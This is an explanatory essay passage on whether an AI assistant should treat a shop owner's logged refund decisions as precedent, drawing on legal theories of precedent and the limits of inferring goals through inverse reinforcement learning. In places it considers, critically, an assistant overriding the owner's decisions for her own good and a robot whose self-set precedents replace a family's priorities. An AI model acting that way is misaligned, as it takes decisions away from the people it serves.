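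One reason for courts to follow past decisions is that people rely on them when making plans. But only legitimate expectations count, and a past decision doesn't create one by itself. In the encyclopedia's example, a company that orders stationery in January may lead its supplier to hope for another order, but it doesn't owe the supplier one. An expectation becomes legitimate if the institution has a practice of following its decisions, but that practice then needs its own justification.

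A more basic problem with inferred rules is that the people affected usually don't know they exist. A customer can't rely on a pattern the assistant found in a private log, though she might rely on a refund she heard about. A single user can come to rely on the assistant's habits, such as where it files her receipts. The assistant then has a reason to warn her before it changes them, but she can still change her mind. A firm's customers and suppliers may rely on how it has treated them, though contract law generally ranks a contract's express terms above past dealings. The public has the strongest interest in being able to plan, and the obvious way to serve that interest is to have an official approve and publish the rule. People are then relying on a stated rule rather than an inferred one.

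**Economy of effort.** In 1921 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that judges could hardly cope if every past decision were open to challenge in every case. An AI can reconsider a refund in seconds, so its own effort matters little. The log matters because it saves the owner's effort. Without it, the assistant would have to keep asking her. This is a good reason to use the log, especially for a single user, who has to answer every question personally, while an assistant in a firm can put its questions to several people. But a presumptive rule already saves the owner nearly all of that effort. Making the rule binding would save her little or no more time, and she would have to step in whenever it went wrong.

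For public bodies, saving time by following past decisions can conflict with the law. English courts allow an official with discretion to adopt a policy, but the official must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A benefits program that applied an inferred rule without exception would have trouble meeting that standard.

**Expertise.** *Precedent and Fairness* points out that lower courts will make more correct decisions by following higher courts if the higher courts know more. This doesn't explain why a court should follow its own past decisions. In 2020 Chief Justice John Roberts voted to strike down a Louisiana abortion law because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Texas law in 2016. He had dissented in the Texas case, and the Court that decided it was not obviously wiser than the Court of 2020.

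The owner knows more than the assistant about what she wants, and experienced staff may know things about a firm's work that no manual contains, so their expertise is a reason to give their decisions real weight. It is a much weaker reason for a model to follow its own earlier decisions, or those of the model it replaced. Unlike courts, AI models have steadily improved, so a new model that deferred to an old one would usually be deferring to a worse decision-maker. In public work, expertise also has to be weighed against accountability, since an official may know the most about a case and still have no authority to make policy.

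Precedent restrains judges from simply deciding as they like. This argument looks the most promising for AI. A judge with odd views affects the cases in one courtroom, whereas a popular model could make the same mistake in thousands of shops. Customers might also talk it into generous refunds. A single user can often see a bad result and reverse it, but a firm may not notice one for months, and someone wrongly refused a benefit may have little power to get the decision changed.

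But a rule restrains a decision-maker only if they can't shape it to suit the result they want. The American Legal Realists, a group of mostly early twentieth-century scholars, argued that judges could find something in past cases to justify almost any outcome they wanted. An assistant that picks the relevant log entries, guesses the owner's reason and writes the rule has even more freedom than those judges. I think restraint is a strong argument for rules that a person has written or confirmed, but a weak one for rules that only the AI has seen.

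Some theorists value precedent because it ends disagreement about what to do. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, Alexander and Sherwin (2004) argue that precedent works best when later judges treat the rules that earlier judges laid down as real rules. They accept that the main drawback is an apparent resistance to change. In *Precedential Constraint, its Scope and Strength*, Alexander (2011) considers three models of precedent and concludes that only one both constrains judges and makes sense. He also concludes that there is no algorithm for deciding when to overrule a precedent, which he sees as part of a general problem about rules. It may be best overall if everyone always follows a rule, yet each person will meet cases where breaking it would be better.

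This theory is strict about what judges must obey, but it assumes that someone laid down a rule. In entry 2, the owner refused a refund without laying down a rule.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought courts had a limited power to make law, reached the same difficulty by a different argument. He held that an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A log of expert decisions might pass that test in some areas. But *Authority, Law and Morality* (1985) adds two conditions. A directive must be, or at least be presented as, someone's view of how others should behave, and people must be able to identify it without reconsidering the reasons it is supposed to settle. An inferred rule usually fails both conditions, because nobody held the view it expresses and the assistant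 can identify the rule only by reconstructing the owner's reasons. If Raz is right, a rule that fails them has no authority until someone with authority adopts it, whether the assistant works for a single user, a firm or a government department.

### What alignment researchers take from law

Researchers who want to use legal ideas in AI alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values and intentions) are mostly not thinking of click logs. Ronald Dworkin thought that judges should look for interpretations that fit the past decisions and then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares this to constitutional AI, which uses written principles. Cass Sunstein thought that judges should reason by analogy from concrete cases and avoid grand theory, which Caputo sees as closer to a method proposed by researchers at the University of Washington.

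The Washington team collected legal questions from an online forum and asked experts which of several AI responses they preferred. They also asked what would change the experts' minds, such as learning that many of the users were children. A language model then varied each case along those lines, and members of the public judged how well an AI had responded to the variations. The team aims to build a library of cases that can guide a model in new situations. Caputo would give the experts less control. He wants the public to choose principles, argue about how they apply to model-generated cases, and give reasons. The results would serve as fixed points for later decisions.

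People who take part in such a process know that their decisions will guide later cases, and they explain them. The objections to binding an AI to a click therefore apply much less to Caputo's cases, if at all. For the same reason, his argument for learning from cases does little to support rules inferred from records that people left while doing their work.

Caputo's proposal still has the problem he identifies in the existing method, because a library of cases doesn't specify which similarities matter. He warns that showing a model this by example alone could require cases covering almost every possibility. He hopes that public discussion of the similarities themselves will help.

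He admires Sunstein's theory partly because it values "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept an outcome without agreeing on the deeper reasons for it. These agreements help people with different values live together, but they may make it harder for a program to extend the outcome to new cases. Suppose the shop has two owners who both refuse the refund in entry 2, one because of the price and the other because she suspects fraud. They will disagree when an honest customer returns an expensive item. Dworkin's method would let the assistant choose whichever explanation made the shop's record look best. But Dworkin conceded that each judge would rely on a fairly individual conception of the law, so the assistant's own moral views could become the owners' policy.

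In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to comply with the content of the law, to use methods of legal interpretation when instructions don't settle what to do, and to use legal relationships as models for trust and cooperation. They present this as a minimum standard for good behaviour, to be combined with other approaches. Much of their case rests on legitimacy. In a democracy, laws come from public procedures that people can take part in and challenge, whereas most current alignment methods rely on company policies or the preferences individual users reveal through their behaviour.

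That argument counts against making inferred rules binding, although Kolt and colleagues don't discuss such rules in these terms. A pattern in a log hasn't been through any procedure, public or private. The argument also raises a difficulty for their suggestion that AI systems borrow the methods judges use. Those methods are legitimate partly because courts also have opposing lawyers, published reasons and a right of appeal. An assistant that distinguishes entry 2 in the style of a judge has none of these unless someone builds them. Kolt and colleagues do call for new institutions, and they want AI systems to justify their decisions with legally valid reasons, but they acknowledge that current techniques for explaining a model's output often fail to capture the real reasons for it. They think today's systems can't yet make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from precedent requires.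 That limit may not last, but better reasoning would not supply the missing right of appeal.

For a shop or a single user, their most useful suggestion comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An agent must follow the principal's instructions and sometimes has a duty to ask what they mean. A new employee unsure what to make of entry 2 in the log could ask the owner why she had refused, and wouldn't need a theory of precedent.

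## How much can a set of past cases settle about a new one?

Suppose the new employee asks the owner about both entries and writes the owner's reasons into the log. The log can then settle more requests. Researchers in AI and law have models precise enough to show which requests. The models represent a past case as a set of factors with an outcome, and define which decisions about a new case are consistent with the old ones.

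### From arguments to constraints

This line of work began in the late 1980s with a program called HYPO, followed in the 1990s by CATO. The standard examples are disputes over trade secrets, where the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant got the secret by deceiving them and weaker if the plaintiff had already told outsiders. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, describe how the two sides argue from such factors. One side cites a past case that ended the way it wants and shares some helpful factors with the new one. The other side distinguishes the past case by pointing out that the new one lacks a helpful factor or adds a harmful one.

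According to Prakken, a researcher in the field, the legal reasoning programs HYPO and CATO generated the debates that good lawyers might have. They did not determine who should win. An assistant handling a refund request needs to know which answers the past cases leave open.

The philosopher John Horty developed a theory of how much past cases settle about a new one. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) gave the first version, which built on a proposal by Lamond, and the book *The Logic of Precedent* (Horty, 2025) gives the fullest. He thinks people reason from precedent all the time outside the law, and his main example is a family.

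### Emma, Max and the shrinking rule

Jo and Jack have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. One evening Emma, who has just turned nine, asks Jo if she can stay up and watch TV. She has done her chores and her homework but hasn't finished her dinner. Jo says yes, because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing. He has also done his chores and left some of his dinner, but Jack refuses because Max hasn't done his homework. Max objects that under Jo's rule, children aged nine or over can stay up.

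If precedents create strict rules, as Alexander and Sherwin argue they should, Max is right and Jo's rule is binding.

On what Horty calls the *natural model*, Max has no grounds for complaint. Jo's decision is an event like any other, and it is only advisory for Jack. He can take it into account, along with how loudly Max will protest, and give it whatever weight he thinks it deserves.

The most common view among legal theorists lies between these two. Jack can distinguish Max's case from Emma's and narrow Jo's rule, so that it now lets children of nine or over stay up *unless they haven't done their homework*. The idea is very old. Aristotle compared this kind of adjustment to the soft lead ruler of Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. But if every later decider can adjust a rule, it's hard to see how the rule constrains any of them. Joseph Raz, drawing on earlier work by A. W. B. Simpson,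 answered that later courts can change a rule only under two conditions:

- The change must only add restrictions to the rule.
- The changed rule must still produce the original outcome in the case that introduced it, and in any later case that relied on it.

Jack's change satisfies both. He could not have replaced Jo's rule with "girls can stay up", because that would have let a seven-year-old girl stay up, and Jo's rule did not cover her. He also could not have limited the rule to children of nine or over who have finished their dinner. That would have kept Max away from the TV, but it would also have sent Emma to bed.

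These conditions seem sensible, but it isn't obvious what justifies them. If Jack believes he can improve Jo's rule, why should he make only improvements that meet these conditions?

### The reason model

In Horty's *reason model*, which contains no rules, a later decider has to respect the earlier decider's view of which reasons outweighed which.

A case consists of a set of factors $X$, an outcome $s$, and a reason $U$, which is a set of factors in $X$ that favour $s$. By deciding the case, the decider ranks the reason above every set of opposing factors present. If the reason was strong enough, then the same reason with further support is strong enough too. So for any set $W$ of opposing factors and any set $V$ of factors favouring $s$:

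$$W < V \quad \text{whenever} \quad W \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ U \subseteq V.$$

The rankings from all the past cases form one combined ordering, which is inconsistent if it ranks some $V$ above some $W$ and also $W$ above $V$. If the past cases are consistent, the model allows a new decision only when adding its rankings keeps the ordering consistent.

In Jo's decision, being nine outweighed an unfinished dinner. In Jack's, unfinished homework outweighed being nine, even with the chores done. These rankings are compatible, so Jack's decision is allowed. If Jack had refused because of the dinner, he would have ranked an unfinished dinner above being nine and contradicted Jo's decision.

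The reason model therefore stops Jack from adding a condition about dinner, just as the narrowing model does. Horty proves that a court can reach a decision under one model exactly when it can reach it under the other. He had already published a proof in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*. The result gives Raz's conditions the justification they seemed to lack, because a court that follows them is keeping to the priorities earlier courts have set, even if it thinks it is only editing rules.

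Horty still prefers the reason model, partly because it draws a sharp line between distinguishing and overruling. A decision distinguishes an earlier case if it departs from that case's outcome but fits the ordering, and overrules the case if it contradicts the ordering. A separate program can check which of the two the shop's assistant has done, which is useful for anyone who wants to let the assistant distinguish the owner's decisions but not overrule them.

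A simpler model ignores reasons. Under *a fortiori* constraint, a decider must repeat a past outcome only if the new case is at least as strong for that outcome, meaning that it contains every factor that favoured the outcome last time and no opposing factor that was absent last time. Liu and colleagues explain that this model is the same as the reason model when the reason includes all the favourable factors in the past case.

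### What the refund log settles

In entry 1, a regular customer returned a damaged item late and the owner paid. Suppose she recorded "damaged" as her reason. Her decision then ranks damage above lateness. When a new customer returns a damaged item late, the assistant could refuse only by reversing that ranking, so it must pay.

If she recorded no reason, the entry shows only that damage and the customer being a regular together outweighed lateness. She might have refused a stranger. Ranking lateness above damage by itself is consistent with the log, so the assistant is free to pay or refuse.

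The owner didn't need to record a reason for entry 2, at least on this list of factors, because the high price was the only one against the refund. By refusing, the owner ranked a high price above the customer being a regular. If a regular customer returns an expensive item late, the assistant must also refuse, since the lateness only weakens the request.

The log doesn't settle a request with all four factors. The owner has never had to weigh damage against a high price, so the assistant can pay because of the damage or refuse because of the price. But the log still limits the reasons the assistant can give. Refusing because of lateness alone would contradict entry 1, and paying because the customer is a regular would contradict entry 2.

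With these four factors, there are nine kinds of request that have something to be said on each side:

| In favour of a refund | Against: late | Against: expensive | Against: late and expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | Open, or refund if entry 1 gives "damaged" as its reason | Open | Open |
| Regular customer | Open | Refuse (entry 2) | Refuse |
| Damaged, regular customer | Refund (entry 1) | Open | Open |

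Without reasons, the log settles three of the nine cases, and two of those are already entries in it. If the owner writes down a one-word reason, the log settles a fourth. Recording a reason helps more when cases have more factors. If five factors favour a refund and the owner names one of them as her reason, her decision covers sixteen times as many combinations as it would without a reason.

A log of bare approvals and refusals therefore supports only a fortiori constraint. The assistant could try to get more out of the log by guessing the reasons, much as CIPHER infers the preference behind an edit, but the extra constraint would then come from the guess. Entry 1, for example, fits two different guesses about why the owner gave the refund. If the assistant guesses that she gave it because of the damage, it must refund new customers for damaged items they return late. If it guesses that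 she gave it because the customer was a regular, it must refund regular customers for undamaged items they return late.

A recorded reason can also be too broad. Later courts sometimes interpret an earlier court's reason more narrowly than that court expressed it, which is hard to fit into the reason model because the model takes the reason as given. The owner might write "damaged" when she meant "damaged by our courier". An assistant that applied the word as written would have to refund customers who had dropped their purchases on the way home.

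The formal work also suggests a test for systems that have no readable rules. A classifier is a program that assigns each situation an outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that a set of past cases is consistent exactly when some classifier could reproduce all their outcomes and never change an outcome when the case for it is made stronger. A developer could test a model trained on the shop's log by taking a request it would refund and adding damage, which strengthens the case for a refund. If the model then refuses, something has gone wrong, even if nobody can say what the model learned.

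### When past decisions conflict

The discussion so far has assumed that past cases are consistent, but real records often contain contradictions. The original reason model fails on such records because it allows a new decision only if the whole record is consistent afterwards. No new decision can remove an existing contradiction, so the model would rule out every decision.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, examines a repair suggested by Horty, which requires a new decision to add no *new* inconsistencies to the record, rather than to keep the record consistent. Canavotto proves that under this requirement at least one decision is always allowed and the past cases never require both outcomes.

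The requirement is also cheap to check. Comparing every possible pair of opposing reasons would be hopeless for a long list of factors, since ten on each side already give over a million pairs. Canavotto shows that it's enough to look through the past cases for two things:

- A *defeater* is a past case that went the other way, where the reason for the proposed decision was present in the past case and the reason for the past decision is present now.
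- A *supporter* is a past case that went the same way for a reason that the proposed decision also relies on, and in which all of the current opposing factors were present.

The model rules out a decision only if that decision has at least one defeater and no supporter. Checking this against a log of 500 entries takes at most 1,000 comparisons.

One of Canavotto's examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only a month there. Mrs B had also spent only a month there, but she had a permanent job and a local bank account, and she won because of the job. The two decisions contradict each other about whether the job outweighs the short stay. Mr C has a permanent job, has spent a month abroad and still owns a house in his home country. He must lose despite the contradiction,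 because his request is weaker than Mr A's, and Mrs B's success doesn't help him because she had no house at home.

The shop's log can work in the same way. Suppose the owner refunds a regular customer for an expensive, undamaged item, which contradicts entry 2. The log no longer settles requests of exactly that kind, because it now contains a precedent for each outcome. But if the item is also late, the assistant must still refuse, because entry 2 still supports refusal and the new refund, which involved no lateness, can't support paying.

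If the owner gave that refund by mistake, one wrong click has reopened a question that the earlier cases in the log had settled. When the log has no earlier cases on a question, a mistake like this decides the answer by itself.

Sometimes each possible outcome of a new case contradicts a past case, and each also has support. Canavotto suggests preferring the outcome with fewer defeaters, provided it has at least as many supporters as the other. This is reasonable for courts that reached their decisions separately, but less so for a log of approvals that all followed the assistant's suggestions.

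Courts can also settle conflicts between past cases by looking at who decided each one and when. In common-law systems, a more recent decision from a higher court normally prevails. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* describes a new trade-secrets case that is at least as strong for the plaintiff as one the plaintiff won, and at least as strong for the defendant as one the defendant won. Since the facts can't settle the new case, the dates of the earlier decisions and the courts that made them might.

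Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) add this information to the formal models in *When Precedents Clash*. They remove past cases that a court with the power to do so has overruled, and cases decided *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. They also allow for cases decided on the same day or in the same week, which can't bind each other because neither court could have read the other's reasons.

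All of this applies quite well to a firm. If a branch manager approves a refund without knowing that the owner has refused an identical one, the assistant should follow the owner. It helps less when one person contradicts herself. The UK Supreme Court usually sits in a larger panel when it overrules its own past decisions, and Di Florio and colleagues mark cases in which a court has the power to do this. An owner's later click has no such mark, but the shop could add one by asking her to tick a box when she means to change her policy.

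### Factors that come in degrees

"Late" and "expensive" are simplifications. The shop's records contain the exact number of days and the price, and most business records include many such numbers.

In *Modifying the reason model* (2020), Horty describes a surprising result of extending the reason model to scales like these. Once factors came in degrees, the model reduced to a fortiori constraint, so the reasons deciders gave no longer made any difference.

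The refund log shows roughly why. Suppose the owner gave "damaged" as her reason in entry 1, and the log records that the customer had made forty past purchases, instead of using the label "regular customer". A customer who has made three now returns a similarly damaged item, equally late. With simple factors, not being a regular customer only meant lacking a point in favour of a refund, and the recorded reason made that irrelevant. On a scale, "has made no more than three purchases" can itself count as a reason for refusing. That reason wasn't present in entry 1, so the owner never ranked damage above it, and the assistant is free to refuse. The assistant can refuse on similar grounds whenever the new request is even slightly weaker on any scale.

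Horty refines the ordering so that the recorded reason matters again. A shop could also go back to simple factors by setting cut-offs, such as treating anything over £200 as expensive. But then whoever picks the cut-off is making policy, because entry 2 covers a £210 kettle if the cut-off is £200 but not if it is £250.

### A robot childminder

Canavotto, Horty and the philosopher Eric Pacuit propose using the reason model to give machines ethical guidance. Canavotto presented the idea at a seminar in April 2023, and *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, summarises it. People would decide particular cases and the machine would build up the priorities from those decisions, so nobody would have to write a complete set of principles in advance. The proposed application is a robot childminder.

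In Jo and Jack's house, such a robot could start with the two decisions about television. If Max does his homework and chores but leaves some dinner, the robot must let him stay up, because Jo has ranked being nine above an unfinished dinner. If Emma has a temperature, neither decision settles the matter. The robot can ask a parent, and the answer becomes part of the ordering.

The reason model does not go beyond what past decisions settle, whereas MedEthEx does so through its speculative clauses. The reason model therefore leaves many questions open, especially at first, and someone has to answer them.

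It also matters who answers first. If Jack is at home when Emma has a temperature, his view of how much illness matters compared with being nine becomes the family's view, and Jo must keep to it or overrule him. Horty accepts something like this. He describes precedent as one sensible way for a group to combine its members' values into shared priorities, but doesn't claim that it finds the best combination. Jo can at least argue with Jack, but if the robot settled open questions itself and stored its answers as precedents, its priorities would gradually replace the family's.

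WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a related project called AXAIS, in which Horty and two colleagues aim to turn large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can apply and explain. They also want to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do when they argue from cases. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) builds on Horty's more general account of reasons. Designers who build ethics into systems that learn by trial and error usually do so through numerical rewards for outcomes. The paper's design adds a separate module that reasons about what the agent ought to do.

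### Who chooses the factors?

Every result above depends on a list of factors that somebody drew up beforehand. The models test whether decisions are consistent given that list, without testing whether the list itself makes sense.

This matters most when the assistant departs from a past outcome. In the reason model, any opposing factor that was absent from the earlier case is enough to distinguish it, however trivial the factor is. Suppose entry 1 gives "damaged" as its reason, and a customer returns a damaged item late, in a box with a torn label. If "torn label" is on the list as a factor against refunds, the assistant can refuse because of the label without contradicting the owner. If the assistant can add factors to the list freely, the log hardly constrains it. If the list is fixed and approved by the owner, the duty to name a relevant difference is much stricter, because a program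 can reject any difference that isn't on the list. But if a case differs in a relevant way that nobody thought of, the assistant can only ask.

Somebody also has to decide whether each factor counts for or against an outcome. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, note that the usual models assume every factor's direction is known, which may be unrealistic. The shop has treated "regular customer" as a point in favour of a refund, but an owner tired of serial returners might see it as a point against. In that case, damage alone outweighed both lateness and a regular customer in entry 1, so the assistant must refund a new customer who returns a damaged item late, even though the owner recorded no reason. If "regular customer" counts in favour, the same two entries leave that request open.

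Before any factors can be weighed, someone has to judge whether they are present, for example by deciding whether a scratch on the base of a kettle counts as damage. Lawyers often work through several levels, from particular facts to general issues. Trevor Bench-Capon has argued that the levels in between play no part in how precedent constrains, but Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. Horty also applies the reason model to vague words, so that past decisions about what counted as damage would constrain later ones. This helps, but those decisions need factors too, such as the depth of the scratch or whether it shows.

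Factors missing from the list are the hardest to deal with. Suppose the owner refused the refund in entry 2 because she suspected fraud, but the log has no factor for suspicion. The model will then treat a high price as outweighing a regular customer and require the assistant to refuse refunds to honest regulars, and the log will still be consistent. A contradiction is more helpful because it shows that something may be missing. When the owner later refunds a regular customer for an expensive item, the assistant can ask her what was different, as GenEth does with conflicting verdicts. If she says she knew and trusted this customer, the list needs a new factor and entry 2 needs correcting.

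## Can the record show which rule people were following?

Even if the list of factors is complete and correct, many rules fit the two entries. Four yes-or-no factors give 16 possible requests. A complete rule assigns either refund or refuse to each, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, complete rules. The log gives the outcome for two of the requests. Each of the other 14 could have either outcome, so $2^{14}$, or 16,384, rules fit the owner's decisions perfectly.

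Most of these are silly, and the assistant can exclude them by assuming that damage and being a regular never count against a refund, and that lateness and a high price never count in favour of one. Only 168 complete rules meet those assumptions, and 70 of them fit both entries in the log. Under 56 of the 70, a regular customer who returns a damaged, expensive item on time gets a refund. The assistant can't conclude that the owner is 80% likely to pay, because it has no evidence from the log that the 70 rules are equally likely.

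Preferring simple rules doesn't show which one the owner followed either. Three rules that use a single factor fit the log: "refund if damaged", "refund unless expensive" and "refund if late". The last is absurd, but the owner did refund the late item and refuse the one returned on time. The other two are equally simple but give opposite results for a damaged, expensive item. A longer log might not help. If the owner refunded a hundred cheap, damaged items and refused a hundred expensive, undamaged ones, both rules would still fit every entry.

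### Inferring goals from behaviour

An assistant that knew what the owner was trying to achieve could work out what to do about a damaged, expensive item. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it attracted them partly because a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a full account of what the person does in each situation.

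Usually more than one reward function explains the same behaviour. Suppose $R$ is a person's true reward function, and $\Phi$ gives every situation an arbitrary number of bonus points, which the person collects on arriving and hands back on leaving:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the action $a$ takes the person from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which sets how much a later reward is worth compared with one now. The bonus points cancel out over time, so the same actions are best under $R$ and $R'$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no method using only behaviour can tell two such functions apart, however much data it has. Researchers get a single answer by adding a convention about the reward function's form. Watching the person in several environments also helps. The survey describes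 a 2022 proof that if actions have different enough consequences across those environments, the inferred goal will carry over to new ones, even though part of it remains unknown.

### One set of actions, opposite goals

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

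One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob, who has been playing confidently, can beat it only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has it. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

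The general argument uses a *policy* $\pi$, which is a full account of what a person would do in every situation, and a *planner* $p$, which is whatever turns the person's goals into behaviour, including all their biases and mistakes. An explanation of the person is a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy from the start. More data therefore can't help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Several explanations always fit:

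- The person is perfectly rational, and their only goal is to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action they take in each situation and 0 for any other.
- The person is perfectly irrational and always picks the worst action, and their goal is the reverse of that one.
- The person has no goals, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.

The same trick works on any sensible explanation. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

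$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

An owner who wants a profitable shop with happy regulars, and mostly acts on that aim, will leave the same log as an owner who wants to ruin the shop but misjudges how to do so every time.

Nobody would believe the second story, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out as needlessly complicated, which would be the obvious objection. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation yields the policy if you run its planner on its goal, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation. Once you have the policy, each of the three odd explanations in the list takes only a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

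They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation would treat that as a bias and paying more for better chocolate as a taste. The policy includes both patterns without marking either as a mistake.

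Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce such complicated behaviour. The odd explanations are built from it, so they would then be slightly longer. The same reasoning may also count against using simplicity in physics, where someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that simply lists every event, yet physicists haven't given up on simplicity because of that. But even if the sensible explanation is the simplest, its reversed twin is almost exactly as simple, and a difference of a few characters of code is weak evidence of what somebody wants. For most purposes, physicists need only laws that predict correctly, whereas an assistant could predict the owner perfectly and still not know which of her decisions she would call mistakes.

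If an assistant only copies the owner, it makes no difference which explanation is right, because they all predict the same decisions. It matters once the assistant departs from her decisions for her own good. When it treated the rule from entry 2 as advisory, it paid a refund she would probably have refused, because it judged that paying would serve the shop better. To justify that, it has to establish that her refusal was a mistake and not a preference. Advisory standing therefore relies more than the other two on separating what people want from what they do, even though it looks the most modest.

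An observer can get around this problem by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about people's goals or rationality that can't be derived from behaviour alone. People must already share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. An assistant might assume that owners want their shops to survive, or that people who regret a decision are usually right to. In the poker example, looking at how Alice reasoned would help, because a calculation based on the cards would suggest that she wanted money. Even then, the observer would have to know what the steps in her reasoning referred to.

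The owner's answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of her goals only if we assume she is honest and knows her own reasons. That is much safer than most assumptions researchers make about behaviour people haven't explained.

### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Researchers call a model of human choice *misspecified* when it doesn't match how people choose. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how much error the three standard models can tolerate.

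The strictest model assumes that people always take the best action, and it tolerates no error. A more tolerant model assumes that people seek reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can. The most tolerant, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people sometimes slip but choose better actions more often. An assistant that uses it will identify the best actions correctly as long as the person takes them more often than any others. That condition fails when someone makes the same mistake most of the time. If the owner wants to refund damaged goods but usually can't see the damage in customers' photos, the assistant will conclude that she doesn't care about damage. To rank all courses of action correctly, not just identify the best, the Boltzmann model must be right about everything except how often people slip.

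None of the three guarantees the right answer if the assistant is wrong about the consequences of actions or about how much the person cares about the future. Suppose the owner refunds regulars because she expects years of business from them. An assistant that assumes she thinks only about this month will mistake her patience for generosity, and may then be generous to tourists who will never come back. Skalse and Abate's proofs concern exactly correct answers, though the two researchers expect a nearly right assumption to give a nearly right goal. But in their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they doubt that anyone will build a model of human choice with no errors, except perhaps in very narrow areas. They point to experiments in which wrong models produced large errors in the inferred goal, and these errors shrank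 as the models improved.

Another common error is to misjudge which options people were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

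They tested such errors in simple grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrated a route and a simulated robot inferred what the person valued. The errors usually did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every class of error. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the harmful and helpful errors cancel out on average if the person would have chosen the same route from their actual options as from the options the robot assumed they had. The serious failures came when each of these sets included routes that the other lacked, and the best route was one that only the robot had considered. In the extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and infers the opposite of what the person wants.

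The refund log could easily produce this kind of error. If the approval screen offers only "refund" and "refuse", but the assistant knows that the shop also gives store credit, it may infer from entry 2 that the owner prefers refusing regular customers to giving them credit, even though she couldn't choose credit on that screen. Recording the options on the screen along with each click would be an easy way to prevent this. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that choices reveal what people value only relative to their options and information. When the data omit a constraint on a choice, the inferred goal can wrongly include the effect of that constraint as a preference.

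### Attention, learning and overestimated rationality

Recent work adds further ways to misread a choice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options without looking closely at both. In this model, the log odds that a person picks one option over the other are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the person would judge that option on careful reflection, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay, and $\eta$ is any habit of favouring it regardless. The choices show only the total. If the owner refunds half of all damaged, expensive items, she may find those cases finely balanced, or she may have strong views about damage and often miss it.

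Uneven attention can even produce a wrong ranking from choices that are mostly right. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over each of the others 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right in every comparison, yet the Bradley–Terry model, the standard method for turning choices into scores, ranks B above A because B beats C so often. More choices of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

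Xing found some evidence of the problem in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from language models. No single set of scores could account for the pattern of votes, although the misfit was small and could have had other causes, such as different people voting on different questions. A more practical finding came from an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about how large the difference was, but their response times revealed a little more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A shop could similarly record how long the owner took over each refund, though a slow decision might only mean that the owner was interrupted.

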